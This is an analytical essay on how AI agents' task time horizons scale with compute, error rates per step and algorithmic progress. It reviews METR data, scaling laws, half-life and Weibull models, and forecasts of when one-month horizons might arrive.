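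Whitfill and colleagues avoided this problem by building a series for OpenAI's R&D compute directly from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They found that compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, which implies an elasticity of about 1 and constant recalcitrance per hour of horizon. To convert dollars into operations, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. Their result also averages slow growth in the early years with faster growth in recent ones.

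Measures of effort can grow at different rates even within one company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centers tripled each year, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Computing power roughly quadrupled each year because newer chips do more calculation per watt. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, spending on compute has tripled each year at OpenAI and quadrupled each year at Anthropic. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

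All these totals include the compute that serves customers. About half of OpenAI's compute went to R&D in 2025, and a larger share in 2024, so its R&D compute must have grown more slowly than its total. If the share in 2024 was two thirds (an invented figure), R&D compute tripled in 2025 while the total quadrupled.

Effort also includes labor, which Whitfill and colleagues consider in an appendix. They combine labor and experimental compute in a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. The powers are about 0.67 for labor and 0.33 for compute, and they cite an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. If we apply the same powers to effort as a whole, which is a simplification, staff and compute together grow by a factor of only 2.3 a year. The elasticity on the long trend then becomes 1.53, and recalcitrance per hour falls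 even on the slowest estimate of horizon growth.

The table compares these measures. It leaves out the 196-day trend where the data on effort cover only recent years.

| Measure of effort | Growth per year | Elasticity, 196-day trend | Elasticity, 131-day trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 times | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Training cost | 3.5 times | 1.03 | 1.54 |
| OpenAI's total computing power | 4 times | | 1.39 |
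| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times | | 1.76 |
| Training compute and staff combined | 2.3 times | 1.53 | 2.28 |

But a staff count leaves out the work AI systems do. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That doesn't mean useful research labor doubles every month, since the use started from a low level and much of it may replace low-value work. But if human and AI labor together grew by a factor of 3.1 a year, the elasticity on the long trend would return to 1. On the 131-day trend, labor would have to grow by a factor of about 8 a year. The gap between 1.6 and 8 is wide enough to allow for Davidson's uncertainty about whether AI progress has become easier or has just received more labor.

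### Which scale suits which question

A company needs the elasticity to estimate what its next model will cost. To double the horizon, it has to multiply its compute by 2^(p/g), which is 2.4 on the 196-day trend, 1.8 on the 131-day trend and 1.6 on the 109-day trend. These differences compound over several doublings. Ten doublings would take a horizon from one hour to 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work. That would require about 5,600 times as much compute at an elasticity of 0.80, and about 320 times as much at 1.20.

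Budgets are also limited, so the rising cost per doubling matters even if recalcitrance per hour is falling. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Spending can't grow several hundredfold from there, so most of the increase in compute would have to come from better chips, or better methods would have to reduce the compute required.

Hours of horizon are the natural unit for someone who benefits from giving AI ever longer tasks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two software engineers who use the same coding agents. One wants to hand over the longest task that an agent can do with an acceptable error rate, and keeps benefiting as horizons grow. The other has to check the code every few hours, and only wants each stretch of work to be right more often. Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, this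 engineer eventually notices little difference between model generations.

On the logistic curve from METR's method, with β equal to 1, a rise in horizon from 1 hour to 4 lifts the success rate on one-hour tasks from 50% to 80%, but the next two fourfold rises lift it only to 94% and 98%. If we measure capability by this success rate, recalcitrance eventually grows as e^((p + g)t), even faster than on the logarithmic scale. Faster growth in horizons makes recalcitrance rise more steeply, because the success rate approaches 100% sooner.

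Fogelson and colleagues asked whether developers with small budgets will catch up with those whose spending grows exponentially, if both benefit from better chips and methods. They prove that the gap always closes in the long run on a measure with an upper limit, such as a success rate. The gap in METR's time horizons keeps widening. They illustrate this with a single trend, in which the leading model's advantage in horizon grows without end, while its advantage in success rate on tasks of 4 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours first grows and then disappears. The same has happened in chess, where the best engines can keep improving against each other, but a cheap smartphone is already strong enough to beat the world champion.

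The logarithm of the horizon has no upper limit. If the horizon is a power law in compute, a developer whose compute grows faster keeps increasing its lead on a log scale too. So rising recalcitrance doesn't imply that extra spending stops producing an advantage.

The unit of capability matters less for the speed of a takeoff than it seems to. If recalcitrance depends only on the horizon that models have already reached, and the past relation continues, then on the 196-day trend each doubling of the horizon needs 2.4 times as much effort as the last to take the same time. After Bostrom's crossover, AI systems supply most of that effort. Progress then speeds up if a doubling of their horizon multiplies their effort by more than 2.4, and slows down if it multiplies it by less. On the 131-day trend, the threshold is 1.8. These thresholds are the same whether we measure capability in hours or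 in logarithms.

We would need to know how much research effort a system with a given horizon supplies, and the horizon trend doesn't measure that. If a system with twice the horizon did twice as much research, progress would slow down on the 196-day trend and speed up on the 131-day trend. If it did only 1.5 times as much, progress would slow down on both. AI systems also contribute labor rather than chips, at least at first, so an elasticity calculated from compute may not apply to the effort they add. Whitfill and colleagues' main model leaves out labor and excludes a software-only singularity, a runaway improvement in software without additional hardware.

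### Inputs that grew together

The calculations so far compare two growth rates, which doesn't show that one caused the other. Compute and staff grew over the same years, and methods improved. The elasticity of 0.80 for training compute is calculated by attributing the whole rise in horizons to compute, including the part due to better methods. Whitfill and colleagues estimate an elasticity of about 0.45 with methods held fixed.

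Two hypothetical cases with different returns to compute could produce the same historical record, in which training compute grows fivefold each year and horizons double every 196 days. In the first, compute causes all of the growth in horizons, either directly or by making possible the experiments that improve methods. In the second, the true elasticity of horizons with respect to compute is only 0.2, and the rest of the growth comes from researchers' ideas, which would arrive at the same rate without the extra compute.

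We could tell the cases apart if growth in compute slowed. Suppose it fell to 2.5 times a year, which Epoch AI finds is the growth rate of the combined power of newly sold AI chips. If compute had caused all of the growth in horizons, their doubling time would lengthen from 196 days to 344. If compute had an elasticity of 0.2, it would lengthen only to about 220 days.

Such a slowdown is plausible within a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing their compute faster than the world's supply of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. In an illustration by Epoch AI, companies with 20% of the world's AI compute quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, after which they can't grow much faster than the total. Even then, the test might not isolate the effect of compute. Whitfill and colleagues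 point out that the same investment drives both compute and hiring, so a company that buys fewer new chips may also hire fewer researchers.

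## How small falls in error produce long gains in horizon

Compute and time horizons have risen together, but that doesn't explain why more compute should lengthen horizons, or by how much. The simplest explanation treats a long task as a chain of steps in which an error at any step can ruin the result.

### From errors per step to length of task

Suppose a task has n steps and the model has a probability ε of making a fatal mistake at each one. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that the chance of a mistake stays the same however the earlier steps went. The probability of completing all n steps is then (1 − ε)ⁿ. To find the longest task the model completes with success rate q, we set this equal to q and solve for n:

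n = ln(q) ÷ ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(q) ÷ ε

The approximation works when ε is small. At a 50% success rate, −ln(q) is 0.693, so an error rate of 1% gives a horizon of about 69 steps, and an error rate of 0.1% gives about 693. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9%, less than one percentage point, makes the horizon about ten times as long.

The table lists the accuracy per step that a model needs for each doubling of its 50% horizon.

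| Horizon (steps) | Accuracy needed per step | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | |
| 2 | 70.7% | 20.7 |
| 4 | 84.1% | 13.4 |
| 8 | 91.7% | 7.6 |
| 16 | 95.8% | 4.1 |
| 32 | 97.9% | 2.1 |
| 64 | 98.9% | 1.1 |

If a model moved down one row each year, its yearly gains on a test of single steps would shrink from 21 points to 1, while its horizon kept doubling. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

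### Counting steps in a simple task

Sinha and colleagues also measured horizons on a task with a known number of steps. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This takes no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure comes from carrying out the steps. The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

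All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant error rate of 1% would have taken 69 turns to fail that often. Larger models lasted longer, and the gains from size showed no sign of diminishing, although Sinha and colleagues, with at most four sizes per family, did not try to fit a scaling law.

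The models fell short of 69 turns because their error rate rose during the task, while the formula assumes it stays constant. To find out why it rose, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, though models with more than 200 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) largely avoided this decline. When some earlier answers were wrong, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models. Language models learn to continue text in a likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

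In another experiment, the models received many words at once, and the researchers measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, these results correspond to error rates of about 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.19% per step. GPT-5's fivefold lead over Claude 4 Sonnet therefore reflects a difference of about 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step. Adding numbers is very different from software development, and Sinha and colleagues consider progress on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

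### A half-life for AI agents

METR's tasks don't come with a count of steps, but the time they take a person can stand in for one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need. Success then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive material decays, and the 50% horizon, h, is the agent's half-life:

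probability of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

An agent with a one-hour half-life succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. The result for the four-hour task is the same whether we divide it into four steps or four hundred. The model also explains how an agent can do a day's work but not two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday and the same chance on Tuesday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both.

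Ord ran no new tests but used the published charts of Kwa and colleagues to draw half-life curves for six agents, and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. The half-life curve fitted the results for people less well. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing mistakes, or that the chart may mix people of different ability.

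### Linking errors to compute

To get from compute to horizon, we also need to know how error rates respond to compute. Fogelson and colleagues derive this from scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's loss. Even a perfect model couldn't predict every word of a text, so loss has a floor. The part above the floor, called reducible loss, follows a power law:

L = A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, and A and α are constants. The reducible loss, L, is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model produces the right next word. If an answer requires T right words in a row, the chance of at least one wrong word is about L × T, as long as that product is small.

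The error rate is therefore proportional to the loss and falls as C^(−α). The horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, so it rises as C^α, and α is its elasticity with respect to compute.

### Metrics on which developers converge

Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if the gap between any two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially at different rates shrinks to zero in the long run, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Success rates are meek, and so are error rates, because they can't fall below zero. A developer with little compute eventually catches up on both, but not on horizons, which are mighty.

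Assuming reasonably smooth growth, a metric without an upper limit can also be meek, but only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Suppose the logarithm of one developer's compute grows twice as fast as the other's. The ratio between the two logarithms approaches 2, so the difference between the logarithms of those logarithms approaches a constant. Any metric that grows faster than the double logarithm, including a power law such as the horizon, leaves a gap that never closes.

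In the invented example below, the error rate halves whenever compute quadruples. Two developers start with an error rate of 10%. In each period, one multiplies its effective compute by 16 and the other by 4.

| Period | Error rate, more compute | Error rate, less compute | Horizon, more compute | Horizon, less compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| 1 | 2.5% | 5% | 27 steps | 14 steps |
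| 2 | 0.63% | 2.5% | 111 steps | 27 steps |
| 3 | 0.16% | 1.25% | 443 steps | 55 steps |
| 4 | 0.04% | 0.63% | 1,774 steps | 111 steps |

The gap in error rate is widest after the first period, at 2.5 percentage points, and shrinks to 0.6 by the fourth. Over the same periods, the gap in horizon grows from fewer than 15 steps to more than 1,600. Fogelson and colleagues point out that export controls on AI chips would only delay a rival on a meek metric, as long as the rival still benefits from better chips and methods, but could keep it behind permanently on a mighty one.

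### The gap between 80% and 50% horizons

If the failure rate is constant, the 50% horizon should be ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.8), or about 3.1, times as long as the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was roughly five times as long. Ord compared the prediction with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes and 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, and thought the difference small enough to be noise. But 80% horizons were shorter than predicted for models in general, and noise should produce errors in both directions.

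METR's curve-fitting method caused some of the discrepancy because it penalized steep curves. METR (2026) found that this penalty generally lowered 80% horizons across all models. METR corrected the mistake in March 2026.

Another possible cause is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with Weibull curves, which have an extra parameter, κ, that describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. A κ of 0.7 would make the 80% horizon a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, as METR found. Because of these results, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

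But the same curves would appear if the failure rate were constant within each task and some tasks were harder than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half the tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. Overall, it succeeds on about 80% of 10-minute tasks and 50% of 45-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is 4.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon. The failure rate seems to fall with length only because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind.

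Tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. METR reports that GPT-5's runs all succeeded or all failed on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. If each of six runs had an independent 50% chance of success, this would happen on only about 3% of tasks. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks of average difficulty for their length. A constant failure rate with a 59-minute half-life implies a similar horizon of 19 minutes, although the two figures come from different analyses. On randomly chosen tasks, Moss's estimate drops to less than a minute. The size of this drop is disputed, since a statistician who works with METR replied that a similar statistical model gave recent leading AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's estimates.

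Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that METR's curves alone, however accurate, cannot show that failure rates fall during a task. Zhao then compares pairs of runs with single runs. If each task has its own constant failure rate, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a two-hour task. If failure rates fall during tasks, the pair of successes is less likely than the single success.

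Zhao found no clear evidence of falling failure rates for any model. For the five leading models on METR's original tasks, the rates seemed to rise, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. This second result is less certain because it disappeared on the newer suite when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people, and because it depends on the assumption that long and short tasks have the same mix of easy and hard ones. A rising rate could also mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time people need.

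A single error rate is therefore too simple to describe an agent, but horizons can still respond to errors as the formula predicts. If an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, halving the rate on every task doubles its horizon at every level of reliability. This fits the nearly equal doubling times of 80% and 50% horizons. It also fits Hamilton's results, in which better models had lower failure rates throughout, with no clear change in κ.

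We know much less about horizons at very high reliability, where there is little data and the estimate depends on the choice of curve. According to Ord, the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long.

### How much compute it takes to halve errors

The mechanism does much worse at predicting how much compute it takes to double the horizon. Chinchilla, a widely used scaling law from 2022, predicts loss from a model's size and its amount of training data. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate under this law takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, which corresponds to an α of about 0.15. Under the mechanism, doubling the horizon should also take roughly 90 times as much compute.

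Training compute grew only about 2.2-fold in the 196 days that horizons took to double, if it grew 4.5-fold a year, or 2.4-fold if it grew 5-fold a year. If each doubling had required 90 times as much compute, it would have taken about three years. GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds would then have grown to about 8 seconds by the time o3 came out, but o3's actual horizon was 110 minutes.

Some estimates make the discrepancy even larger. Ord told 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. That corresponds to an α of 0.05, the value used for the invented losses in the first section's table. The estimates probably differ partly because total loss, which includes the floor, falls more slowly than reducible loss. On either estimate, the independent-steps model gives the right type of curve but far too shallow a slope.

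### What could fill the gap

Better methods, which scaling laws don't include, explain part of the difference. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, that is a factor of about 2 every 196 days. Effective compute then grows 4.4-fold each time the horizon doubles, still far less than 90-fold. Better methods would explain the whole difference only if they had cut the compute needed about 1,000-fold each year.

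That comparison assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Fogelson and colleagues cite research suggesting that much algorithmic progress raises α, so the savings grow with the size of the training run. Even so, a 4.4-fold increase in effective compute would double the horizon only if α were about 0.47, three times the Chinchilla value.

The time a task takes people may also be a poor measure of how many steps it has. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI models as their human time rises from 2 minutes to 30, so a model that can do the shorter ones can do most of the longer ones without a much lower error rate per step. This range covers 3.9 of the 11.7 doublings between GPT-2 and o3. If we assume these 3.9 doublings took no extra effective compute and spread its growth over the rest, each remaining doubling took about 9 times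 as much effective compute, which still leaves a factor of ten to explain.

Recovery from mistakes could account for much of the gain in horizon. In the formula, ε includes only fatal mistakes, but an agent can often notice that a program has crashed and try something else. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 1% of steps. If it repairs none of them, its horizon is 69 steps. Repairing half raises the horizon to 138 steps, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 693. The horizon grows tenfold even though the agent makes mistakes just as often, and its loss on ordinary text could also stay the same.

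Agents have become better at changing course when an action fails. Kwa and colleagues classified the causes of 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later o1. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating actions that didn't work, and o1 failed that way only twice. GPT-4 gave up too early in 8 runs, and o1 in 16. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks, so the counts are clearer evidence of a change in the kind of mistake than of its effect on horizons.

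Hamilton reads a κ below 1 as a sign that agents succeed by overcoming problems along the way. If that is right and κ is 0.7, halving the failure rate makes the horizon 2.7 times as long, so doubling the horizon would take about 23 times as much compute instead of 90. But this holds only if failure rates fall during tasks, and Zhao found no clear evidence that they do. If they rise, doubling the horizon takes more than 90 times as much compute.

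Training models to act as agents may also help explain the gains in horizon. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it can reduce the mistakes that make a task fail without a matching fall in loss. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may be why the reasoning versions of Qwen3 didn't repeat their earlier mistakes. Another possible reason is that these models don't see their previous reasoning when they start a new turn.

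This kind of training can't explain the whole gap, though, because horizons were already growing too fast before it became common. The first version of GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a year and a half before OpenAI's first reasoning models. METR (2026) puts its horizon at 5.4 minutes on the original tasks. That makes 7.3 doublings in the 49 months after GPT-2, or one every 6.7 months.

The remaining possibility is that the errors that matter for tasks fall faster than loss does. Loss is an average over all the words in a text, many of which don't affect whether a program works. A model that predicts "big" where the text has "large" incurs a loss, but that error wouldn't make a task fail. Suppose decisions important to a task account for only 1% of reducible loss. Errors that make the task fail could then halve several times while total loss changed by less than 1%, and a scaling law for loss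 would not show this.

A lower error rate is hard to distinguish from better recovery, because METR scores only the finished task. A model that makes half as many mistakes has the same horizon as one that repairs half of its mistakes.

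## How horizon rises with training compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how training compute affects horizons by comparing models that the same developer built with the same methods but different amounts of compute. In the two model families they studied, ten times as much compute went with a horizon about 2.8 times as long. Doubling the horizon took about 4.6 times as much compute, far less than the 90 times that a scaling law for loss suggests. They combined this result with a model of how methods improve to forecast horizons if growth in compute slows.

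### From compute to horizon

The model treats the horizon as a function of effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the algorithmic multiplier, which doubles when methods become twice as efficient. F can be any smooth function, but because A and C enter only as a product, a better method must save the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one.

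Methods improve through experiments:

dA/dt = k × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises. E is the compute researchers use for experiments, and k, β and λ are positive constants. Economists use equations of this form to model research in general. Dividing both sides by A gives A's growth rate, k × E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate rises with experiment compute but falls as methods improve, because ideas get harder to find.

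Suppose that β and λ are both 1, so A's growth rate is k × E ÷ A. If a laboratory never increases its experiments, this rate halves each time its methods become twice as efficient. To keep improving at a steady rate, the laboratory has to expand its experiments as fast as its methods improve. With other values of β and λ, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as E. Compute is growing so quickly that A's growth rate should close half the gap to this eventual rate within months.

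The growth rate of the horizon is then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute when methods stay the same. If training and experimental compute keep the same proportions, this becomes

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Horizons and R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Since λ/β is constant too, γ can't have changed. Only a power law has the same elasticity everywhere, so F must be a power law over the range that models have covered. If it remains one, horizon growth will stay the same multiple of compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth.

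The argument depends on horizons and compute both growing steadily. If horizon growth speeds up and compute growth doesn't, then γ or λ/β has changed, or something outside the model is affecting horizons. The assumption about proportions matters less. If the share of R&D compute used for final training runs fell from 20% to 10% over two years, as in our earlier example, while training compute grew fivefold a year, the simplified equation would overstate horizon growth by only about 8%.

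### Leaving out research labor

The equation for A has no term for human or AI researchers. With E fixed, the growth rate of A can only fall as A rises, however many AI researchers a company runs, which rules out a software-only singularity. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is open to dispute, and that their model would stop applying once such a singularity began.

The appendix that adds labor sets λ/β at 0.95. If staff numbers keep growing at their past rate, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Labor makes little difference because staff numbers grow slowly and training compute still lengthens horizons directly.

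AI labor could grow much faster than staff. But if E stays fixed and AI labor doubles whenever A doubles, progress still slows. The appendix raises labor to the power 0.67, so doubling labor supports only another 0.64 of a doubling in A (0.67 × 0.95). Progress would speed up only if each doubling of A roughly tripled the labor. Davidson thinks extra labor has already made AI progress about twice as fast without running short of compute. That counts against the strictest form of the assumption, although compute could still become the limit later.

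### The test on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, log horizon plotted against log compute should form a straight line for any fixed set of methods, with the same slope for each set. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, model families that each include several sizes built with nearly the same methods.

The Llama horizons come from measurements on METR's tasks, though these were less careful than METR's usual ones. The Qwen horizons are estimates based on scores on other benchmarks, so one model could supply several data points. Llama 3.1 comes in only three sizes, so most of the 30 data points are estimates of this kind.

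The researchers gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, then fitted a single slope to all 30 points. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the starting levels did not. The largest models had somewhat shorter horizons than a constant slope would give.

The flattening may have occurred because Meta trained all three Llama models on the same text, although the largest has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a developer with more compute gets the lowest loss by increasing both parameters and text. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. This improved the fit to an R² of 0.949, with a slope of 0.454.

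Within a model family, doubling the horizon takes much less compute than the scaling law for loss suggests. Methods hardly change within a family, so the difference must come from how loss translates into completed tasks rather than from better methods. For example, models with lower loss may recover better from mistakes.

Two families are a small sample, and some flattening remained after the adjustment. A curve whose elasticity falls as compute grows fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. The slope may also apply only to short horizons. Both families date from 2024, and their horizons were probably no more than minutes, like GPT-4's. Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI models in roughly that range, so a given increase in compute could lengthen horizons more there than among tasks that take days.

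### How much came from better methods

The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. Rearranging the equation for horizon growth gives

growth of A = (growth of Y ÷ γ) − growth of C

A horizon that doubles every 207 days has a continuous growth rate of 1.22 a year. Dividing this by 0.454 gives 2.69, the rate at which effective compute must have grown. If training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, it accounts for 1.43 of that. The remaining 1.26 corresponds to methods becoming 3.5 times as efficient each year, the same estimate Whitfill and colleagues reached from their own data. Their 95% interval is about 1.9 to 37 times a year.

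With the same two growth rates, other slopes would give very different results:

| Slope (γ) | Implied gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 7.8 times |
| 0.454 | 3.5 times |
| 0.60 | 1.8 times |
| 0.85 | none |

Every row reproduces the historical growth in horizons exactly, because the calculation attributes to methods whatever growth compute doesn't explain. The 3.5 therefore can't confirm the slope. We also learn little from the elasticity of about 0.47 that comes from dividing horizon growth by growth in effective compute, as we did when comparing horizons with the Chinchilla law. That calculation uses the 3.5, which was derived from a slope of 0.454.

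An estimate from other data would be a better check. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of language models from 2012 to 2023 that found gains of about 2.8 times a year. Whitfill and colleagues regard the two results as a close match. But the earlier study measured how well models predict text, while horizons also reflect post-training. Almost any plausible figure would also fall within an interval from 1.9 to 37.

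If we accept the slope, larger training runs caused about 53% of past growth in horizons, and better methods the other 47%. The test on Llama and Qwen supports the direct effect of training compute. It doesn't show that experimental compute drove the improvement in methods, because compute, staff and knowledge all grew together. The table shows how much this matters if compute growth halves.

| What improves methods | Fall in horizon growth | New doubling time |
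|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute alone | 50% | 414 days |
| Experimental compute and staff | 45% | 376 days |
| Causes unrelated to compute | 27% | 282 days |

### The forecast and the record of 2026

To forecast horizons, Whitfill and colleagues assumed that OpenAI's past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth would continue. They took future spending from OpenAI's projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018 to 2025 rate, and they extended the final year's growth beyond 2030. Under these assumptions, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

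This slowdown delays the one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% reliability by seven years. The delay is longer at 80% because the 80% horizon is several times shorter than the 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings to reach one month when the slowdown begins. For example, if horizons double every 7 months until 2028 and every 21 months afterwards, a milestone two doublings away in 2028 arrives 28 months late, and one four doublings away arrives 56 months late.

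The delay also grows if returns to compute diminish. If elasticity falls as compute rises, which fit the Llama and Qwen data slightly better than a constant elasticity, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

Measured horizons have since exceeded the old trend. Doubling every seven months from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 would give about 5 hours in February 2026. Cotra calculated that the trend through 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours in February was already well ahead of that pace, but the estimate has a wide confidence interval, so the lead could be much smaller.

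A one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, is 3.8 doublings above 12 hours. Even at seven months per doubling, models would reach it in spring 2028, about when the compute path starts to slow, so most of the predicted delay would disappear. If the true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval, models would reach one month in early 2029 at the same pace, and the slowdown would still push that date back.

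Faster growth in compute doesn't seem to explain the lead, because OpenAI's total computing power has grown only about fourfold a year, while recent horizons have grown about tenfold. A forum post titled *METR Time Horizons* predicts that horizon growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. Until then, the derivation's assumption of steady growth doesn't hold.

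Muppidi and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030* that OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running AI. Training makes up nearly $440 billion of this, according to The Decoder. OODA Loop (2026) later reported that OpenAI had raised its projected computing spending through 2030 from roughly $600 billion to around $750 billion.

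The increase in OpenAI's spending from $600 billion to $750 billion would change the forecast little, because the forecast depends more on how fast spending grows than on the total. If OpenAI spread the extra 25% evenly over the years and across research and customer use, horizons would be about 25% longer at each date, equal to a little over two months of progress on the old trend.

A rough calculation suggests that there would still be a slowdown under the plans. For OpenAI's spending on R&D compute to grow at a constant rate from $5 billion in 2024 and total $440 billion by the end of 2030, it would have to grow about 1.9-fold a year. With the 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar, R&D compute would then grow about 2.8-fold a year, and horizons would double roughly every eight months. Actual spending could grow faster at first and slower later.

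Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the supply of chips allows faster growth in the near term.

### Calendar time or effective compute

Forecasters also disagree about whether to plot horizons against compute. The AI Futures Model, a forecast of when AI will automate coding, relates horizons to effective compute. One critic of that model prefers a straight line against calendar time, at least until investment stops or AI greatly speeds up research. The critic notes that before 2010, progress in computer chips followed the calendar slightly better than it followed cumulative investment, and better still than it followed each year's revenue and investment. On this view, a forecaster in 1990 who tried to adjust for spending would have done worse than one who extended the trend line.

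But if a collapse in investment would end the trend, a moderate fall should slow it. Improvements in chips got harder to find, but better computers helped engineers design the next generation, and progress may have been steady because these effects roughly canceled. Chips may also be a poor comparison, because manufacturers learn by producing more of them, whereas a larger training run directly produces a better model.

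The record of AI time horizons is little help in deciding whether horizon rises with training compute or with calendar time. If compute grows fourfold every year, a straight-line trend against the date will fit equally well against the logarithm of compute. The two trends give different forecasts only if compute growth changes.

Differences within a model family are more informative. The Qwen 2.5 models belong to the same generation, so time can't explain why the larger ones have longer horizons. Compute therefore tracks the direct effect of larger training runs better than calendar time does. Calendar time could still track improvements in methods as well as compute does if these depend on a sequence of discoveries that extra compute doesn't speed up much.

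### Methods that work better at scale

Gundlach and colleagues challenge the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. They took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and reversed individual improvements to see how much more compute it needed. Most improvements had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to Transformers from an older type of network, the LSTM, they cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

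The gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the large training runs of 2023 and estimated an advantage of about 350-fold. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters.

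Developers made another gain by following the Chinchilla law and training on more text instead of putting most extra compute into larger models. By 2023 this gain was a factor of about 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

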